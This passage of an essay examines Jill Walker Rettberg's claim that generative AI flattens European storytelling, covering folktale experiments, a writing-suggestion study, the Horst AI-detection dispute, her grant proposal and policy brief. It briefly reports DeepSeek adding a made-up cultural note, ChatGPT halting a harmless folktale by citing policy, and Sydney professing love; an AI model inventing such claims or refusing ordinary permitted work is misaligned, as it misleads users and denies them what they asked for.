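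This is close to the loss that Rettberg forecast, since a better-known foreign story replaced a Norwegian one, but that story is German. Refsum still connects the result to English. She thinks the Grimm version dominates the training data because English-speaking schools have long used it, though she could not inspect the data. In the journal's *Review Reports*, the reviewer Peter Maber called her interpretations very good but noted "quite a lot of speculation". The sample is also small, with 32 versions of one tale.

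The tale also complicates the essay's picture of Norway, because it is a canonical Norwegian story whose villain dies at the end. DeepSeek added a note to one of its versions describing the punishments as psychological rather than violent, "which fits a Norwegian context". Refsum dismisses such notes as fabrications. This one used Norway's reputation for mild punishment as another stock Norwegian detail, like the fjord. In another case, ChatGPT began a text very like the real Norwegian tale, then stopped halfway and cited its usage policy, which made the influence of the developer's rules unusually visible.

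### Writing with suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether AI changes what people write. They had 60 Indians and 58 Americans each write four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, plus an email asking the boss for leave. Some wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept one by pressing Tab.

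The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical. A classifier correctly guessed the writer's country for 90.6 per cent of texts written without AI and 83.5 per cent of those written with it. For the emails, which contain no festivals or dishes that would reveal the writer's country, its accuracy dropped from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the Indians moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than the reverse.

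GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked, and the share who chose Christmas barely changed (3 of 24 without AI, 5 of 36 with it). But their descriptions of Indian food and festivals did change. One participant without AI wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while one with AI wrote about lights, sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". In descriptions of biryani, AI use replaced details such as nutmeg and date chutney with "rich flavors".

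The texts were about fifty words long and written by small groups of crowdworkers, and Agarwal and colleagues did not follow the writers afterwards to see whether the habit lasted. But this experiment comes closest to testing the part of Rettberg's argument that had the least support. The writers chose their own subjects and accepted only some of the suggestions, yet their writing still became more alike.

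### Jørn Lier Horst's last case

In November 2026, the newspaper *Aftenposten* ran books by the crime writer Jørn Lier Horst, one of Norway's best-selling authors, through Skrivera, an AI detector for Norwegian. It reported that six of them showed signs of AI. *Den siste saken* (*The Last Case*), a bestseller from 2025, scored about 73 per cent. Rettberg's *From action to static descriptions* (2026) mentions that another detector, Pangram, classified only 34 per cent of the same novel as AI. These results are so far apart that neither is much use for measuring how much of the book a machine wrote.

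Rettberg laughed when she saw the title because she had already read about so many last trains. She then compared the novel with two earlier books in the series, which Horst wrote well before ChatGPT. The new one has more passages that describe a static setting without moving the action forward, whereas the older ones tended to convey the setting through what the characters did. She also found phrases typical of AI.

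Horst admits that he uses AI and defends it. *Krimkongen skyter seg selv i foten* ("The Crime King Shoots Himself in the Foot") (Gram, 2026) summarises his reply in *Aftenposten*. He says he uses AI to research things like vegetation, building styles and police work, as he once used Google, and to work on his language, roughly as he would use an editor. He insists that he is the writer and stands by every word. His publisher says he broke no rules, and Horst says that Skrivera gave his own defence a score of 72 per cent, according to *A 72.5% AI score for Jørn Lier Horst's bestseller* (Entangled Text, 2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software. *Avisen 'afslørede' bestsellerforfatter i at bruge ai* (2026), in the Danish daily *Politiken*, reports that he has called the hunt for writers who use AI a running "hysteria".

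Horst's defence explains who is responsible for the book, but not whether ChatGPT changed the writing, which is Rettberg's question. An author can approve every sentence and still end up with more description than he used to write. Comparing three novels can't prove that AI was the reason, since a writer's style may change over a long series anyway. Rettberg's comparison is also limited to Horst's prose, and she does not argue that ChatGPT gave him a foreign plot.

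## What does Rettberg ask for, and how does the essay differ from her other writing?

The essay's only recommendation is that "AI development needs the humanities", which people could act on in very different ways. A company could hire folklorists to choose training texts. It could also ask literary scholars to help write the examples for alignment training, or to read a few hundred stories from a finished model and report which plots are most common. These jobs come at different stages of development and address different problems. A folklorist can't do much if alignment training makes the stories bland, and someone who only reads the finished stories can describe a problem but not fix it. Rettberg doesn't choose among these jobs or say who should pay for them.

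Rettberg had already given an answer in *AI STORIES* (2023), her grant proposal to the European Research Council. The proposal used exactly the same sentence about the humanities and then added, "AI STORIES addresses this need." A research team in Bergen would do the work over five years, with funding from the Council. It made sense to omit the added sentence from a magazine essay, whose readers don't fund research, but she put nothing in its place.

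### A brief for Brussels

Rettberg made more practical proposals in a brief for European policymakers. On 23 January 2024, according to the University of Bergen's *New Challenges to Democracy*, researchers from the university and the Norwegian research institute NORCE met policymakers and experts from the European Commission and stakeholder organisations in Brussels. The researchers had prepared briefs on ten problems facing democracy. Rettberg had finished hers by 14 December 2023, so it is not a later expansion of the essay.

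Rettberg, in *Generative AI poses a risk to European culture*, makes these recommendations:

- Support the development of national and European AI models.
- Create legal frameworks for collective rights, so that developers can train on copyrighted works while creators keep their rights and receive payment.
- Release European material that is not under copyright as open datasets for training.
- Give priority to data in small and minority languages, and work with the language communities to make it accessible.
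- Help the public understand how generative AI works, so that people can use it without falling for its biases and flaws.

Under a collective licence, an organisation that represents many writers or publishers sells permission to use all their works at once and divides the fee among them. Developers then don't have to track down thousands of authors. Such a licence would be essential for Rettberg's own example, Cardamom Town. Egner died in 1990, and Norwegian copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so an open dataset could not include the story until 2061. It could include the nineteenth-century collections of folktales about the Ash Lad. Without licences, a Norwegian model might therefore draw much more on those folktales than on Egner's story.

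Rettberg's proposal about small languages does not settle who controls the data. Making a language's texts "accessible" could mean handing them to a foreign company. Her condition that the language communities take part gives them some say, but she does not explain whether they could refuse, charge a fee or set rules for what developers build.

The advice on public understanding is the easiest of the five proposals to carry out and possibly the most useful in the short run, though it does little for people who don't know what to ask a chatbot for. The proposals on training data are meant to help those people.

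Tenen came closer to describing what Rettberg asks for when his reply in Issues in Science and Technology credited the essay with encouraging curated datasets. But Rettberg gives no budget or deadline, and "support" could mean anything from a small grant to a publicly owned rival to ChatGPT.

### Four obstacles

Rettberg lists four obstacles to generative AI that supports European culture. The commercial obstacle is that the dominant companies are American or Chinese and have no incentive to use European training data. The legal obstacle is that good texts are usually under copyright, and data scraped from the web may contain personal information, such as people's photographs. The infrastructural obstacle is that Europe needs more capacity for research and development. The cultural obstacle is that computer science and statistics developed around numbers, so people who build systems from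 language, images and records of human behaviour need help from other fields.

The essay's entire recommendation concerns this last obstacle. The brief lists it as one of four problems but leaves it out of the recommendations, which are for Europe to have models, data, licences and public education, and which don't mention literary scholars.

The commercial obstacle seems overstated. American companies want European customers, and by then their chatbots could already write in many European languages. But they have much less reason to pay for a Norwegian children's book, which would hardly improve a model's general performance. If Rettberg is right about their incentives, collective licensing alone won't get Egner's book into ChatGPT, because it only makes it easier to buy something the companies don't particularly want. They are more likely to use free datasets. Licences would be more useful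 to the developers of a publicly funded Norwegian model, who would want the book.

### When a Norwegian AI seemed unnecessary

Rettberg was once less sure that Norway needed its own model. In a December 2022 blog post, within a week of ChatGPT's release, she called ChatGPT multilingual but monocultural. She was surprised by how well it answered in Norwegian and thought this could mislead people, since its information about Norway presumably came mostly from English sources. It also tended to use American formats, such as the three-paragraph essay and standard self-help advice.

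But she expected this to change. OpenAI had aligned InstructGPT, the model behind ChatGPT, with the judgements of about 40 contractors. Now thousands of people around the world were rating ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI knew which country they were connecting from. OpenAI might learn what Norwegians preferred and adjust ChatGPT's answers for them, so that Norway wouldn't need to build its own AI to have one that reflected its values. She compared this to customised advertising, so she may not have entirely welcomed it. In a reply to a reader below the post, she took nearly the opposite view, that more countries and regions should train AI on their own data. She mentioned the Māori, who insist that anything trained on their language data must follow their rules.

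The brief follows the reply rather than the post, but Rettberg doesn't explain there why she no longer relied on user feedback. A good reason not to rely on feedback is that ratings can't easily teach a model a story it never offers. A Norwegian child who enjoys a story about a guardian spirit in the forest will give it a thumbs up whether or not the plot is Norwegian. Feedback is better suited to correcting a model's opinions and manners, because ratings can teach it which of its answers people like.

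### A hypothesis for grant reviewers

Rettberg is more cautious about what she knows in the grant proposal than in the essay. She begins with Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that told a *New York Times* journalist in early 2023 that it was in love with him. She argues that Sydney had learned from human stories and said what an AI in a story would say, and that it was neither conscious nor crazy. From this she hypothesizes that narrative archetypes in the training data shape what language models write.

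Rettberg distinguishes representational bias, which researchers already knew about, from a deeper bias she suspected in the structure of whole stories. Representational bias concerns words that occur close together. For example, if "she" appears near "nurse" more often than near "doctor", a model will tend to make its nurses women.

To test this, the team would prompt existing models and analyse the stories they produced, as Rettberg and Wigers later did. It would also train new models on particular kinds of story, such as Norwegian folktales, Indigenous Australian climate fiction or fan fiction about the Norwegian teenage drama *SKAM*, and see which patterns appeared in their output. To keep the researchers' expectations from influencing the results, Rettberg suggested automating the analysis or giving it to readers who knew nothing about the project.

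Training new models is the more valuable test, because prompting alone can't separate the effects of training data from those of alignment. Adding different amounts of Norwegian fiction to the same general training data, to find out when the plots begin to change, would be more informative than training a model only on Norwegian folktales. A model trained only on folktales would presumably write something like them, which would reveal little about a commercial model trained on a few of them among billions of web pages. Rettberg did allow for mixing genres and for further training of existing models.

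Rettberg hoped to "confirm or disprove" the hypothesis and listed disproving it among the project's risks. She also rejected what she called hard determinism, the idea that archetypes dictate how people tell stories. People draw on archetypes, but they also rebel against, remix and make fun of them. She thought a strict theory of story structures, which is too crude for human storytelling, might suit AI better because, in her view, a language model identifies patterns without understanding them.

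Parts of the proposal are less cautious. Rettberg calls the preliminary evidence "compelling", and she ends by warning that without the research, Europeans risk losing parts of their heritage to models that flatten cultural differences. Applicants for this kind of grant have to promise large gains as well as admit risks. Hers was one of 255 successful proposals out of 1,829, according to the Center for Digital Narrative's *2024 Annual Report*.

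### The same robbers for different readers

Cardamom Town appears in the proposal, the brief and the essay, in partly identical sentences. The surrounding claims differ much more.

| Text | Readers | Strength of the claim | Use of Cardamom Town | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, December 2022 | Anyone curious about ChatGPT | ChatGPT is monocultural, but this may not last | None | User feedback; in a reply, national and regional models |
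| Grant proposal, 2023 | Research Council reviewers | A hypothesis that may prove false | Shows that stories differ between cultures | Five years of research |
| Policy brief, December 2023 | European policymakers | American influence is a fact, and loss of heritage is a risk | Shows what Europe could lose | Models, data, licences and public education |
| Essay, Winter 2024 | Readers of an American policy magazine | Loss is "likely" if developers neglect culture | Main example of a story AI might bury | The humanities |

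The biggest change is between the proposal and the brief, both of which Rettberg wrote in the same year. In the brief, she told policymakers as an established fact that "Anglo-American genres, styles and ideas are the basis" for what models like ChatGPT produce, although in the proposal she was asking reviewers for money to find out whether the stories in the training data shape a model's output. She has a reasonable excuse, since governments can't wait until 2029 for the results before deciding whether to fund Norwegian models, but she could have told them that they would be acting on a plausible guess.

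The essay is somewhere in between, because Rettberg kept hedges such as "likely" and "might well" on her forecast but dropped the doubt about how the loss would come about. She also dropped the distinction between biased associations and borrowed plots. This weakens the essay, because she uses the Midjourney experiment, which is about associations, to support a warning about plots. The brief handles this better by giving the woman nurse as an example of known bias and then introducing the loss of stories as a subtler problem.

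The essay also omits the remark about rebellion and parody. The line about templates to live by is in both the proposal and the essay, but only the proposal, which the reviewers read, adds that people often refuse the templates. Without that qualification, magazine readers could easily take Rettberg to mean that children who watch enough Disney films will grow up to favor harsher prisons.

In return, the essay is much more accessible than the proposal, which is so full of Propp, Lévi-Strauss and other theorists that few people outside literary studies would finish it. The essay takes a couple of minutes to read, and anyone who has followed useless instructions from the internet will understand the example of the dryer. It also leaves out the European institutions, which suits American readers, who can do nothing about Norwegian copyright. Rettberg also corrected her claim that people who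 grew up in Norway or Denmark after 1950 know Cardamom Town, changing the date to 1955, the year the book came out.

The Center for Digital Narrative later used the essay's bolder wording to present AI STORIES in its annual report, including the lines about Disney, gangsters and buried stories. The project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, still has the original "if my hypothesis is correct".

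### For literary scholars

In December 2024 Rettberg published "Repeating Ourselves with Generative AI", a six-page article in *CounterText*, a journal that studies what its editors call the post-literary. Callus and Corby (2024) included it in an issue on AI and literature, alongside pieces by poets, artists and critics. Readers of that issue probably didn't need to be told that the humanities matter. The issue addresses a different problem. Aquilina, Callus and Corby (2024) introduce it in *Artificial intelligence and the post-literary difference* by observing that half a century of digital experiments has changed what people think of as literature.

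Rettberg's title is about repetition and doesn't mention America, Europe or national heritage. Her co-director, Scott Rettberg, called his contribution to the same issue "Shed Not a Tear for Literature in the Age of AI", and the Center's annual report quotes him as saying that "there is nothing to fear here". The two don't necessarily disagree, since AI could be very good for literature as an art while making ordinary bedtime stories more alike. Still, humanities scholars don't all take the same view of AI, so a company that followed the essay's advice and hired a literary scholar might hear either concern or reassurance.

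### AI STORIES today

The project began in 2024 and, according to the University of Bergen's *AI Stories*, now has three postdoctoral fellows, including Refsum, and a doctoral candidate. The team has settled on India instead of Nigeria for its third case study, alongside Scandinavia and Australia. It is also no longer studying only written stories. Rettberg's 2026 article, which has "cultural mistranslation" in its title, is about podcasts generated by Google's NotebookLM.

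It has become less clear whether Rettberg's theory treats language models as "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. In the proposal, she agreed with critics who use the term, but the University of Bergen now describes the project as challenging their view. The two positions can be reconciled if a stochastic parrot can pick up plots as well as phrases, but the model would then still be a stochastic parrot, though a more capable one.

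### What has happened to the proposals?

The Norwegian government asked the National Library to find out what copyrighted texts add to Norwegian language models. The library worked with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology on a project called Mímir. The researchers trained comparable models with and without these texts and tested them on a range of Norwegian language tasks. Newspapers and books generally improved the results, but fiction tended to make them worse.

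This is a problem for anyone who wants to pay novelists for training data, because a scheme that paid according to these scores would reward newspapers and give little or nothing to Egner's heirs. But the tasks tested skills such as answering questions and summarising, and a model can summarise a news report without knowing how a robber becomes a fire officer in Egner's story. If the purpose is to preserve stories, somebody has to test the models on stories, and Rettberg's literary scholars would be well qualified to do it.

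Norwegian models do exist. The National Library made its NB-Llama models by training Meta's Llama further on Norwegian text, and the University of Oslo has done the same with models from the French company Mistral. This costs much less than training a model from scratch, but it means the models had already learned from a huge amount of foreign material before their Norwegian training began. They may write better Norwegian than the originals and still produce stories in which Freya goes into the forest.

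The European Parliament adopted a report on copyright and generative AI in 2026. It called for developers to disclose which protected works they use and to pay for them, and it favoured voluntary collective licensing for each sector, which is close to what Rettberg had proposed. The report is not binding, and the Commission would have to propose a law before companies had any new duty to pay. The Commission has also announced an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors. There is no sign that Rettberg's brief influenced either institution. Writers' and publishers' organisations had been demanding payment for their own reasons, mainly concern over who gets the money when a model is trained on a book. Even if a company paid every author in Norway, its chatbot might still never produce stories like theirs.
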